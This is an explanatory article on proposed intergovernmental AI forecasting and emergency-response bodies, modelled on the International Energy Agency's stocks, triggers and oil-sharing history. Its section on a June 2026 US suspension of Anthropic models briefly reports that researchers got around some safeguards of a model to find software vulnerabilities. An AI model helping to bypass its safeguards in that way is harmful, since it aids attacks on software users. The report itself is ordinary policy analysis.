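# Permanent intergovernmental bodies for sharing AI forecasts and coordinating emergency responses

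## What forecasting and emergency bodies do

A permanent intergovernmental body is an organisation of states with a standing legal basis, a regular budget and a secretariat, whose staff gather data, write reports and prepare decisions. Governments already run such bodies for oil, weather, disease and nuclear safety. Several proposals would create one for artificial intelligence, to pool what governments know and expect about the technology and to coordinate their response when something goes wrong. The closest working precedent is the International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 after an oil embargo. It publishes energy data and projections, and its members release emergency oil stocks together in a crisis. As of December 2026, no organisation both pools this knowledge and coordinates emergency responses for AI.

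Pooling forecasts, coordinating a response and lasting as an institution are separate tasks, and a body can manage one without the others. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, pools forecasts but has no emergency stocks to release and cannot order an evacuation. The G20, a group of large economies, coordinated economic stimulus in 2009 without any permanent staff.

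### Pooling forecasts

Forecast pooling means combining data, probabilities or scenarios from several governments or experts into a joint assessment of what is likely. Some of these are much easier for members to share than others.

The simplest information that members share is raw data, meaning measurements that nobody has interpreted yet. National weather services, for example, send each other temperature, pressure and wind readings around the clock. An agreed indicator takes more negotiation, because members have to settle on one quantity, one way to measure it and often a threshold. For El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world, the threshold is a sea surface temperature 0.5 °C above average, according to WMO (2026).

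Members can also pool probabilities. WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* draws on forecasts from a group of designated centres, and puts the chance of El Niño conditions at nearly 100% through March 2027, 90% for February to April and 80% for March to May. Each figure covers a stated period, so anyone can score it afterwards. Pooling also shows how closely forecasts agree. WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026) treats the narrow spread between individual forecasting systems as a sign of high confidence. That inference depends on the systems being independent, since models that share a flaw can agree and still be wrong. Weather services can use decades of past forecasts to check for shared flaws.

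A scenario is a projection of what would follow from stated assumptions, with no claim that the assumptions will hold. For example, the IEA's long-term outlooks project energy demand both if governments keep their present policies and if they meet their climate targets. Events cannot prove a scenario wrong or count against it as they can against a probability forecast. This makes scenarios less useful for learning who forecasts well, but it is probably also why governments that would never agree on a probability can often agree to publish scenarios.

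### Coordinating a response

An emergency procedure needs a trigger, which is a condition set in advance that starts the procedure. An indicator doesn't necessarily start one. For example, WMO declares an El Niño when the Pacific passes 0.5 °C above average, but no government is then required to act. Many governments still acted in 2026, and the shared forecast shaped the response. WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) describes national and local governments declaring states of emergency to free extra resources, and UN agencies using the forecasts to prepare in advance.

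Where a trigger does carry duties, they range from a message to a common operation.

| Degree of response | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | The state where the trouble starts tells the others | Nuclear safety: a 1986 convention obliges a state to report an accident whose radioactive release may cross a border |
| Advise | A central body recommends measures | Health: when the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international public health emergency, it issues recommendations that do not bind governments |
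| Assist | Members send help to the state in trouble | Nuclear safety: under a companion convention of 1986, a state can request experts and equipment through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Act jointly | Members carry out one plan together | Oil: IEA members agreed in March 2026 to put 400 million barrels on the market |

Joint responses of the last kind are called collective actions, and they are rare. The IEA (2026) counts the March release, which followed the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, as its sixth since 1974, after one each in 1991, 2005 and 2011 and two in 2022. They are also slow to complete. All 32 members agreed to the release on 11 March, but *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that by 15 October about 330 million barrels had gone out and roughly 100 million were still to come. The total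 had grown because some members gave more than they first pledged. The agency called the release a buffer and said that the return of regular shipping through the strait mattered most.

### What makes a body permanent

The Union of International Associations' *Types of International Organization* gives the rule that a standard yearbook uses to decide which bodies count as intergovernmental organisations. It has three requirements: a formal agreement between governments, at least three member states, and a permanent secretariat with ongoing tasks. The *IGO codebook v2.1*, which accompanies a dataset that political scientists use widely, also requires a headquarters and a full meeting at least once every ten years. These requirements are easy to meet, and a body could meet them all and still be useless in an emergency.

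A body that has to forecast and respond depends mainly on four features. The legal basis, usually a treaty, keeps obligations in force when a government changes and makes leaving a formal act. The secretariat carries out the body's work. A regular budget, which members normally pay by a fixed formula, means the staff don't have to raise money for each project. Decision rules set out in advance who votes and how many must agree, so that members don't have to argue about procedure when a crisis begins.

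A summit series has few or none of these. In *Cooperation under Autonomy*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) define informal intergovernmental organisations as groups of at least three states whose senior representatives meet repeatedly, based on shared expectations, without a treaty or secretariat. The G20, for example, has a chair that rotates among its members instead of a secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal cite an older distinction between true organisations and conferences "whose staffs do not function between meetings". Most forecasting work happens between meetings, and emergencies can happen at any time.

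There are already many international meetings on AI. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet next in New York in May 2027. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states with companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue has a mandate from a General Assembly resolution, and the UN now also has a scientific panel on AI. However, two days of talks followed by a ten-month gap cannot replace a secretariat.

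Informal intergovernmental groups can last. Vabulas and Snidal traced 149 of them, the earliest from 1815, and found that 19 (13%) had ended without a replacement, compared with 34% of formal organisations. They warn that the informal groups are generally younger and have had less time to fail. "Permanent" therefore describes a body's legal and administrative standing, not whether it will survive. Only 11 of the 149 groups acquired both a treaty and a secretariat, which took more than 20 years on average. A government that starts with summits and hopes they will become a formal organisation would probably wait a long time.

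Whether to restrict membership is a separate choice. A club, such as the IEA, admits only states that meet set conditions. A universal body, such as the WMO, is open to every state and usually sits within the United Nations. Clubs tend to decide faster, but universal bodies can claim to speak for more of the world. Much of the disagreement about an AI body is over whether speed or broad representation matters more.

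### Frontier AI, compute and national AI institutes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Anyone writing an indicator for AI has to account for this, because a fixed threshold that picks out the few most powerful systems today may describe ordinary products soon after.

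Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. It appeals to people who design institutions because it is physical and expensive, and a few countries dominate its supply chain. Ho and colleagues thought major AI projects might be easier to track because advanced AI depends on large computing resources. They also cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million in compute today would cost $1 million in four years. Monitoring the biggest data centres may show where the frontier is, but it reveals less and less about who can reproduce the frontier capabilities of a few years ago.

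National AI institutes are government bodies that test AI models and study their risks. Any international body would probably rely on them, since they hold much of governments' AI expertise. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has tested models jointly with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, and in April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose trained parameters anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that include evaluating models before release. Institutes in several countries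 exchange methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

These offices are new, and their position can change. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report, based on a White House official's account, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. An international body that drew its evidence from such an institute would be exposed to similar changes in its member governments.

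### How earlier surveys sorted the options

The idea of an international body for AI goes back at least to 2018, when France and Canada envisaged an intergovernmental panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. By 2023 there were enough proposals to need sorting. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 of them and grouped them by function into seven models:

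- building a scientific consensus
- reaching political agreement among states and setting norms
- bringing national policies and rules into line
- enforcing standards, limits or bans
- "stabilization and emergency response"
- running research projects jointly
- sharing out the technology and its benefits

Forecasting falls under scientific consensus-building in this scheme. For example, Kemp and others proposed a panel to measure, track and forecast AI progress. It would produce a full assessment every three years and quicker reports on special issues.

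The entry on stabilization and emergency response covers early warning, coordinated reaction to incidents, and measures to prevent unintended conflict between states. The usual examples are the Financial Stability Board, where central banks and finance ministries watch for weaknesses in the financial system, and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. Maas and Villalobos added two examples they thought others had neglected, the WHO's emergency declaration and the 1986 nuclear notification convention. They found few proposals to apply the model to AI, chiefly a "Global Foresight Observatory" and a "Geotechnology Stability Board", but well over a dozen proposals for enforcement. They also raised their own objection that countermeasures against a dangerous system already in use might come far too slowly.

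Maas and Villalobos do not include the IEA among their examples, and its two jobs, forecasting and emergency response, fall under different headings. They did suggest that researchers study hybrids, including a forum that would combine scientific and political consensus-building and perhaps emergency response. Later proposals describe something similar.

In the same year, Ho and colleagues grouped eight functions that might need international effort into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the models and computing power they need for safety work. None of the four is an emergency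 body, and the commission comes nearest to pooling forecasts. Ho and colleagues considered the commission's aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but cautioned that a commission with broad political representation might fail to reach a scientific consensus and that the pace of change might favour lighter advisory panels.

Both surveys are now best read as history. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the British taskforce that grew into the AI Security Institute was still a proposal. The classifications remain useful because they show that in 2023 people had thought a good deal about how to study and restrain AI, but much less about what governments would do together in an emergency.

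### The precondition test

Most of these proposals are based on an analogy with an institution that works, such as an "IAEA for AI" or an "IPCC for AI". Testing the analogy means identifying the older institution's preconditions, which are the features of its field that it relied on to work, and checking whether AI has them.

In the oil release of March 2026, about two thirds of the volume that members had committed by the middle of the month came from government stocks, and most of the rest came from stocks that companies are legally required to hold. A pledge of 400 million barrels would mean little if oil could not be stored, if governments did not know how much they had, or if a barrel from Japan could not roughly replace one from the Gulf. It is far from obvious that AI offers anything governments could similarly store, count and release.

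Maas and Villalobos cite critics who had already begun to reason this way. Roberts pointed out that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. Bak-Coleman and others noted that climate science has rich data and well-understood mechanisms, whereas researchers who study digital technologies often lack access to the data. The IAEA's slow development weakens the nuclear analogy. States founded the agency in 1957, and it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation with the treaty of 1968, and gained its stronger inspection powers only in 1997.

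That chronology also complicates the test, because governments built some of the preconditions themselves, such as inspection powers or a habit of sharing data. The IAEA's were built over forty years. Other preconditions are inherent in whatever is being monitored, and no treaty can supply them. Where AI lacks a precondition, the test must therefore also consider whether states could create it before the technology changed again.

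## How the International Energy Agency works

### From embargo to agency

In late 1973 Arab oil producers embargoed exports to the United States and the Netherlands, and oil prices rose to record levels. The importing countries had no agreed way to share the remaining oil. Most of them belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of industrial market economies, but the OECD could act only by unanimity, so any one member could block a joint response. Much of the IEA's design makes sense as an attempt to avoid both problems in a future crisis.

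Governments took eleven months to go from the first proposal to a signed treaty. Richard Scott describes the negotiations in the first volume of the IEA's official history (1994). Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, proposed an "Energy Action Group" of Europe, North America and Japan in a London speech on 12 December 1973. Thirteen oil-consuming countries met in Washington in February 1974, where the United States offered to share part of its own supply in an emergency. A drafting group then worked in Brussels from March to November without France, which had not accepted the Washington conclusions. The OECD's council approved the new agency on 15 November 1974, and three days later sixteen countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program. They began applying it provisionally the same day, more than a year before it entered into force.

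The founders also considered calling a conference for each crisis, which Scott calls "a certain formula for failure". An oil-sharing scheme needs staff and data in place before a crisis. The OECD already had a building, statisticians and legal status, and placing the agency there made it look less like a bloc preparing to confront the oil producers. However, only 16 of the OECD's 24 members were ready to join, and under its normal rules any of the other eight could have blocked the agency's decisions.

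The IEA was set up as an autonomous body inside the OECD with its own treaty. Its Governing Board consists of ministers or officials from the member countries. It makes binding decisions, mostly by weighted majority, and appoints the executive director. The budget is formally part of the OECD's, but the votes of the countries that approved it on the Governing Board are enough to pass it in the OECD council, so countries outside the IEA cannot hold it up. France, which hosted the OECD, could have vetoed the whole arrangement, but it abstained, as did Finland and Greece. All three joined later, France and Finland only in 1992.

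### Stocks, demand restraint and the two thresholds

Saeima's *Par Nolīgumu par Starptautisko enerģētikas programmu* (2024), the Latvian law approving the agreement, contains the text as amended in 2022. Each member must hold emergency reserves equal to 90 days of net oil imports, based on the previous calendar year's daily average. The treaty originally required 60 days and provided for the increase. A country whose net imports average a million barrels a day must therefore hold 90 million barrels, while a net exporter has no obligation. Members can meet part of the requirement with spare production capacity or the ability to switch quickly to another fuel.

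An annex defines which oil counts as stocks. Members include oil in refinery tanks, bulk terminals, barges and tankers in port. They exclude military stocks and oil in pipelines, service stations and tankers at sea. They also deduct 10% for oil that would be inaccessible even in the worst emergency, a rule the drafters meant to be provisional. Without such detailed definitions, two governments could both report 90 days of stocks but count quite different kinds of oil.

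Each member must also keep a programme ready for reducing oil consumption, which the treaty calls demand restraint. The programme can include public appeals, fuel switching or regulation.

Two thresholds set the size of the response. When the group loses, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to 7% of its normal daily consumption, every member must cut its own consumption by 7%. When the loss reaches 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. In both cases, members use stocks to cover the remaining gap and share the available oil. "Normal" means the average of the latest four quarters for which the agency has data. A member with more than 90 days of stocks may use the excess instead of cutting consumption. If members' obligations use up half of the required reserves, the board must decide on further measures.

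A separate rule, the selective trigger, applies when a supply loss would reduce a single member's consumption by more than 7%. That member absorbs the first 7%, and the others make up the rest in proportion to their own consumption.

### How members divide the oil

When the whole group is short, the treaty calculates how much oil each member may keep, in four steps:

1. Permitted consumption is normal consumption minus the required cut.
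2. The group shortfall is everyone's permitted consumption minus the oil actually available to the group.
3. Each member must cover part of that shortfall from its stocks, in proportion to its share of the group's required reserves. Since required reserves depend on net imports, this comes to its share of imports.
4. A member's supply right is its permitted consumption minus its stock obligation.

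A member whose supplies exceed its supply right owes the excess to members with less than theirs. Available supplies include domestic production. The official Dutch print of the original treaty, *Overeenkomst inzake een Internationaal Energieprogramma* (Tractatenblad, 1975), also lists "all crude oil available to the group", which the Latvian copy omits.

Suppose three members normally consume 200 units in total, and supply falls to 180. The loss is 10%, so the 7% cut applies.

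| | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| Normal net imports | 40 | 60 | 40 | 140 |
| Permitted consumption | 93 | 55.8 | 37.2 | 186 |
| Owed from stocks | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Supply right | 91.3 | 53.2 | 35.5 | 180 |
| Actual supplies | 96 | 50 | 34 | 180 |
| Must give up | 4.7 | – | – | 4.7 |
| Entitled to receive | – | 3.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

Country A produces 60 units at home and still has to give up some oil. Because its imports are low, it has to hold smaller stocks relative to its consumption, but it makes the same 7% cut as the others. A is paid for the oil at a price based on comparable commercial sales, as the treaty requires.

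The formula also contains the closest thing the treaty has to a penalty, because it treats every member as having cut consumption and drawn on its stocks, even if it hasn't. If B never built up its reserves, its supply right is still 53.2, and it has to find the missing 2.6 units itself.

The higher threshold mainly protects stocks. If supply in the example fell to 176, a loss of exactly 12%, a 7% cut in consumption would leave 10 units for stocks to cover, while the 10% cut would leave 4.

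### The finding and the vote to stop it

The secretariat starts the procedure by issuing a finding, which it must do when a loss reaches a threshold or can reasonably be expected to. The treaty sets deadlines for the steps that follow.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The Management Committee, made up of senior officials from each member, meets to check the data | 48 hours after the finding |
| The committee reports to the Governing Board | A further 48 hours |
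| The board meets to review the finding | 48 hours after the report |
| The board can vote to stop, limit or reschedule the measures | A further 48 hours |
| Members put the measures into effect | 15 days after confirmation |

These deadlines add up to 23 days, though the second volume of the IEA's official history gives 24. The board can unanimously adopt any emergency measure at any time, so members could act on the first day if they all agreed.

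The measures go ahead if the board does nothing, so nobody has to vote to activate them. The founders wanted a technical decision by international civil servants to come first, because in 1973 the need for a political decision had prevented any joint response. Scott calls giving this power to a secretariat a significant innovation in international organisation.

Stopping the measures is hard. Each member has three general votes, and another 100 votes are divided among members according to oil consumption. In the 2022 table, which covers 30 countries, the United States has 45 of the 190 votes, Japan 17, Germany 10 and the smallest members 3 each. Cancelling a group-wide activation requires 60% of all votes and also 68 of the 90 general votes, which takes at least 23 countries. Any eight members, however small, can therefore keep the measures in force. Cancelling help for a single member under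 the selective trigger requires 81 general votes, or 27 of the 30 countries. A majority can apply obligations that members have already accepted, but adding new ones requires unanimity.

The secretariat uses judgment as well as percentages to make the finding. It compares normal supplies with an industry forecast and subtracts its own estimate of the disruption, drawing on information from governments, diplomats and oil companies. In 1980 Ulf Lantzke, the first executive director, told members that the system was meant for politically or economically motivated export cuts, war and major natural disasters, and not for strikes, normal market fluctuations or shortages that would soon end. These exclusions are sensible, but they let the secretariat decide that a 7% loss does not qualify.

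A member that disagrees can request a finding. If the secretariat has not made one within 72 hours, the member can take the matter to the Management Committee and then to the board, which can activate the system by ordinary majority. This route loses the advantage of automatic activation, because supporters have to win a vote.

### What the companies contribute

Governments learned in 1973 and 1974 that only the oil companies knew in enough detail where the oil was and where it was going. The treaty therefore requires each government to ensure that companies in its jurisdiction supply the data the system needs. Some of the reporting is routine, but in an emergency the executive director can also request two special questionnaires, one completed by the large international companies and one by governments, covering the smaller firms. Each questionnaire covers the current month, the two months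 before it and the two after. The later months matter most because they include shipments that companies have scheduled but not yet delivered.

The treaty limits this reporting. The routine company data that governments share excludes patents, customer lists, individual sales and geological information, and the secretariat must keep what it receives confidential. A government cannot use the routine system to learn anything about a company that its own laws would not let it obtain at home.

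Companies also carry out most of the sharing. They first voluntarily reroute cargoes, knowing which countries are short. If that isn't enough, they offer particular deliveries, and industry experts working with the secretariat in Paris match the offers. Governments give companies direct orders only if the voluntary steps fail. Scott's early law review article on the agency also mentions an arbitration centre for disputes between the parties to these emergency sales.

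Competing oil companies that exchange delivery schedules and agree on who will supply whom would normally risk prosecution as a cartel, so the system needs exemptions from competition law. A 1975 energy statute provides these in the United States, and the European Commission granted one for Europe in 1983. The arrangement worked in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The secretariat asked the US government on 9 August to approve data reporting by American companies, and received approval on 17 August. European companies needed no further approval. The US statute was due to expire at the end of September, and Congress had to renew it during the crisis.

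Even with good reporting rules, the agency did not always get good data. After 1981 it ran another monthly questionnaire, meant to reveal trouble before it became an emergency. The figures were never accurate or consistent enough, and the board dropped the questionnaire in 1993. The two emergency questionnaires produced much better data.

The agency developed its forecasting alongside this system. According to the IEA's own history, it collects energy data from more than 180 countries and has published a monthly oil market report since 1983 and its long-term *World Energy Outlook* annually since 1998. This work now covers much more than oil, and it has caused political problems for the agency, including US pressure over its scenarios and the founding of a rival agency for renewable energy.

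### Reviews and exercises

A standing group of government experts reviews each member's stocks and its plans for reducing demand, and the agency examines individual countries in a regular cycle. The IEA also held seven tests of the sharing system between 1976 and 1992, some lasting more than two months. For these tests, the organisers invented a disruption large enough to trigger the system, the secretariat calculated supply rights, and company staff came to Paris to match offers. The IEA held a separate exercise for coordinated stock releases in 1988.

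The tests trained staff and exposed faults. As a result of one test, companies were given more time to submit deliveries they had already arranged among themselves, partly to reduce their legal risk. The tests involved no real contracts, movement of oil or compulsory orders, so they could show that the arithmetic and communications worked, but not whether a government would actually let its oil go to a neighbour.

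### The failure of 1979

The first real crisis came when the Iranian revolution virtually stopped the country's oil exports in December 1978. In March 1979 the board estimated that supply could fall about 2 million barrels a day short, and agreed that members would reduce their demand by that amount, roughly 5% of their consumption. The decision was not legally binding. It also set only a group target and let each government choose its contribution, so nobody could say afterwards which country had failed. The board only "expressed its expectation" that companies would distribute oil fairly, according to its conclusions in Hansard (1979), the record of the British Parliament. By late 1979 oil prices had doubled since the start of the year.

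In 1979 the group's loss of oil supply never came near 7%, so the treaty's main trigger did not apply. The drafters had designed that trigger to respond to physical shortages, but a fairly small shortage did severe economic damage by raising prices, as nervous buyers competed for the available oil.

Sweden did pass the threshold, and in May 1979 it asked the board to activate the selective trigger. This was the only formal request for activation in the agency's first twenty years. Too few members supported it, and the board asked the secretariat to investigate. The secretariat attributed the shortage to a severe winter, reduced Soviet deliveries, technical problems and price controls. Companies have less reason to send oil to a country that holds its prices down, and other members were presumably reluctant to make up the difference. Several oil companies said they would consider helping,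 and the shortage eased without a decision by the board. A British minister's answer in Hansard (1982) confirms that two members had temporary shortfalls above 7% between 1978 and 1980, and that the agency handled both without oil sharing.

The agency did somewhat better when war between Iraq and Iran removed another 4 million barrels a day in late 1980. Members agreed to draw on stocks, which were high, and urged companies not to make panic purchases. Spot prices still rose to about $40 a barrel, but the worst was over by January 1981. It is unclear how much credit the IEA deserves. Scott quotes a 1982 study by Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave, who thought that companies would probably have run down their stocks anyway, because storage was full and interest rates were high. But they thought it helped that governments stayed out of the bidding and let companies use their emergency reserves.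 Robert Keohane also analyses these years in *After Hegemony* (1984), his study of how institutions help states cooperate.

### A looser procedure and its first use

The board responded with two decisions that supplemented the treaty. In 1981 it committed itself to meet promptly in any supply disruption, even one well below 7%. In 1984 it adopted the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures, which put stock releases first. The board's chairman calls a meeting when a significant loss of world supply occurs or is imminent, and members then agree how much each will release and what else each will do. The procedure has no fixed percentage or formula, and it doesn't require cargoes to be redirected from one member to another.

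This flexibility reversed the main idea of 1974, because members once again had to make a political decision before acting. In 1995 the board went further and decided that, even if a loss passed 7%, members would normally consider stock releases and demand restraint before sharing oil. The treaty's system remained in force as a last resort.

The new approach had its first real use in the Gulf crisis. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 and the UN embargo that followed took 4.3 million barrels a day off the market, and spot prices doubled within two months. The IEA collected data and made preparations but released no oil, arguing that other producers were making up the loss. *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil*, an editorial in the Oil & Gas Journal during the crisis, called the delay unfortunate and the 7% trigger arbitrary. It also predicted that Japan and Germany would probably refuse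 to share oil if asked.

On 11 January 1991 the board agreed a plan to make 2.5 million barrels a day available, and let the executive director, Helga Steeg, decide when to start it. She activated it on 17 January, the day the air campaign against Iraq began. About four fifths of this was to come from stocks and most of the rest from lower consumption. Unlike the 1979 decision, the plan gave nearly every country a figure for each measure. France, Finland and Iceland, which were not members, also took part.

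Buyers took only about half of the oil that the United States and Germany offered. Peter Huggins, an IEA official, argued that the amount on offer was what mattered, because it reassured traders. The agency's experts agreed that the plan had calmed the market, but they thought the coalition's early military success had been decisive. The board ended the plan on 6 March.

### From 2005 to 2026

The next release came in 2005, after hurricanes Katrina and Rita damaged oil installations in the Gulf of Mexico. Members released oil again in 2011, when civil war disrupted Libyan exports, and twice in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The two 2022 releases totaled 182.7 million barrels, a record at the time.

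The March 2026 release was more than twice as large. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, starting a war that effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. Eleven days later, on 11 March, members agreed to release 400 million barrels. Soon afterwards, IEA (2026) published country plans totalling 426 million barrels: 280 million from government stocks, 119 million from companies' compulsory stocks, and 28 million from additional production in Canada and Mexico. The United States pledged 172 million barrels and Japan almost 80 million. The breakdown was provisional, and several countries had yet to give details.

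Members moved at different speeds. Japan announced it would start releasing oil by 16 March without waiting for the IEA's formal approval. Countries in Asia and Oceania were to supply oil immediately, while the IEA expected oil from Europe and the Americas only from the end of the month.

Oil prices rose nearly 4% on the day of the announcement, according to IENE's *IEA Tackles Iran War Oil Price Spikes with Record Stocks Release Plan* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report. One analyst said that traders had already expected the release. Others pointed to the daily rate. If members released 100 million barrels over a month, that would supply about 3.3 million barrels a day, against a disruption of around 20 million. The whole 426 million barrels would replace the disrupted supply for about three weeks. The price rise doesn't show that the release failed, since prices might have risen further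 without it.

As far as the record shows, the IEA has activated its formal sharing system only in exercises. Scott confirms this up to 1994. The six collective actions were all coordinated stock releases, with some demand restraint or extra production added, and none used the treaty's formula. The 2026 disruption was probably large enough to qualify for formal sharing, since 20 million barrels a day is almost a fifth of world consumption. Members still chose to release stocks first, in line with the board's 1995 policy.

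### The preconditions behind the design

The obligation to hold stocks has mattered most in practice. A former chairman of the Governing Board, writing in illuminem for the agency's fiftieth anniversary, also considers it the IEA's most important early achievement. It worked because oil and the oil trade had several features that suited it.

**Oil is measurable.** Governments can express consumption, imports, stocks and losses in barrels. Members can identify a 7% loss only because they know roughly what normal consumption is. The secretariat still has to estimate how much oil a crisis will remove from supply, but it starts from a baseline that members accept.

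**Oil can be stored**, so members can pay for emergency stocks in quiet years and use them later. When the board agreed to act in March 2026, members had more than 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks, and companies held another 600 million because governments required them to.

**Oil is largely interchangeable.** A barrel released in Texas eases the market for a buyer in Japan, even if it never goes there, so one country's contribution can help another. But oil products aren't perfect substitutes. Refineries need particular grades and drivers need petrol rather than crude, so European members contributed mostly refined products in 2026.

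**An oil shortage affects every member.** It raises the world price, so a country that refuses to help still faces higher prices. Members are not equally exposed, and an exporter can even gain. The founders also left out the producing countries, so members did not have to agree on a response with the governments that had imposed the embargo.

**Companies can report oil flows.** The large oil companies already tracked their cargoes for commercial reasons. Governments had legal authority over these companies and could protect them from competition law when they shared information.

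The system also depends on a large member willing to contribute heavily and on having enough time to act. The United States offered to share its oil before the agency existed, and it supplied about 40% of the volume pledged in March 2026. A procedure that can take 23 days is tolerable because tankers spend weeks at sea and members hold stocks equal to 90 days of imports. The stocks give governments time to meet, argue and check the figures before the shortage reaches most consumers.

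## The case for a club of countries that depend on foreign AI

Most countries import advanced AI, much as most founding members of the IEA imported oil. A ministry, hospital or company in an importing country usually pays to send requests over the internet to a model running in a data centre that the supplier owns or rents, and the supplier can cut off access at any time. Some analysts therefore want importing countries to form a club that would guarantee its members access to AI without each having to build everything itself.

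### The argument for a club

In 2026, Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* proposed agreements on AI modelled on the IEA. The article defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems, networks or hardware to influence another country. It argues that dependence on AI is riskier than dependence on most commodities, which come from many producers by many routes. A handful of companies can withdraw access to AI, and their home governments can press them to do it.

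The article recommends that a country keep control of the AI systems that matter most to it and rely on trusted partners for the rest, under reciprocal legal commitments. This is a middle course between accepting dependence and producing everything domestically, which only a few countries could plausibly manage, according to the article. It cites the IEA as evidence that this approach can work, because the agency's members became more secure without producing all their own oil. For AI, it proposes formal agreements among like-minded states to guarantee access and reduce the risk of a cutoff, though it notes that no such agreements exist yet.

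The article gives little detail on how the club would operate. It suggests four diplomatic projects: linking electricity grids, hosting computing for one another, buying renewable power for data centres and aligning investment rules. Only hosting comes close to sharing AI. For example, France and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed in February 2025 on a one-gigawatt data centre in France that would supply the UAE with computing. The article does not propose a reserve, a trigger or a secretariat, all of which the IEA needed.

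Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, provides much of the missing argument, although he is sceptical of several versions of the idea. In *Import Imperatives*, he argues that importers need the best models because their companies will compete with firms that have them and their attackers will have models nearly as good. He also thinks importers are very unlikely to build such models themselves. The size of the gap supports him, as *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute.

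Leicht describes three risks for an importer. The supplier may keep raising its prices, reduce supply because it wants the computing capacity for something else, or cut the importer off. His *Cut Off* predicted in May 2026 that access to the best models would narrow. He expected developers to hold models back for security reasons, computing capacity to run short, and the US government to use its control over access as leverage in other disputes. A single importer can do little about any of this. A group could share the cost of a fallback and would be harder for a supplier to ignore.

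### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department issued the order.

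Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its Mythos partners abroad.

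The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it also trained a new filter to block the technique. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

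The order alarmed American allies. It came three days before a G7 summit in France, and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". President Macron said he expected progress on wider access within weeks. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* found the summit's outcome inconclusive and took the episode as proof that allies can lose access to a frontier model overnight.

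The episode is good evidence that the US government can stop exports of a model within hours, but weaker evidence that it wants to coerce its allies. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks officials were worried about domestic cybersecurity and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, so the harm to foreign users was unintended. The Arab producers of 1973, by contrast, chose their targets. A club can try to deter a supplier from deliberately hurting its members, but deterrence doesn't help when the supplier isn't thinking about them.

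The practical harm was probably small as well. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and users could return to the models they had used the week before. The cutoff would also have been hard to measure against a 7% threshold like the IEA's. Users lost all of Fable 5 but only a small part of the AI available to them, so whether the loss crossed the threshold would have depended on what members had agreed to count.

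### What members could hold instead of oil

Countries that import AI have no direct equivalent to the oil reserves that importers build up in quiet years, because a model produces each answer when someone asks for it. Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* concludes that a disruption would therefore take effect immediately and leave governments little room to respond. Members could still hold some of the means of producing answers, or secure promises of supply from others.

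| Reserve | How fast it loses value | Does it replace a lost frontier model? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
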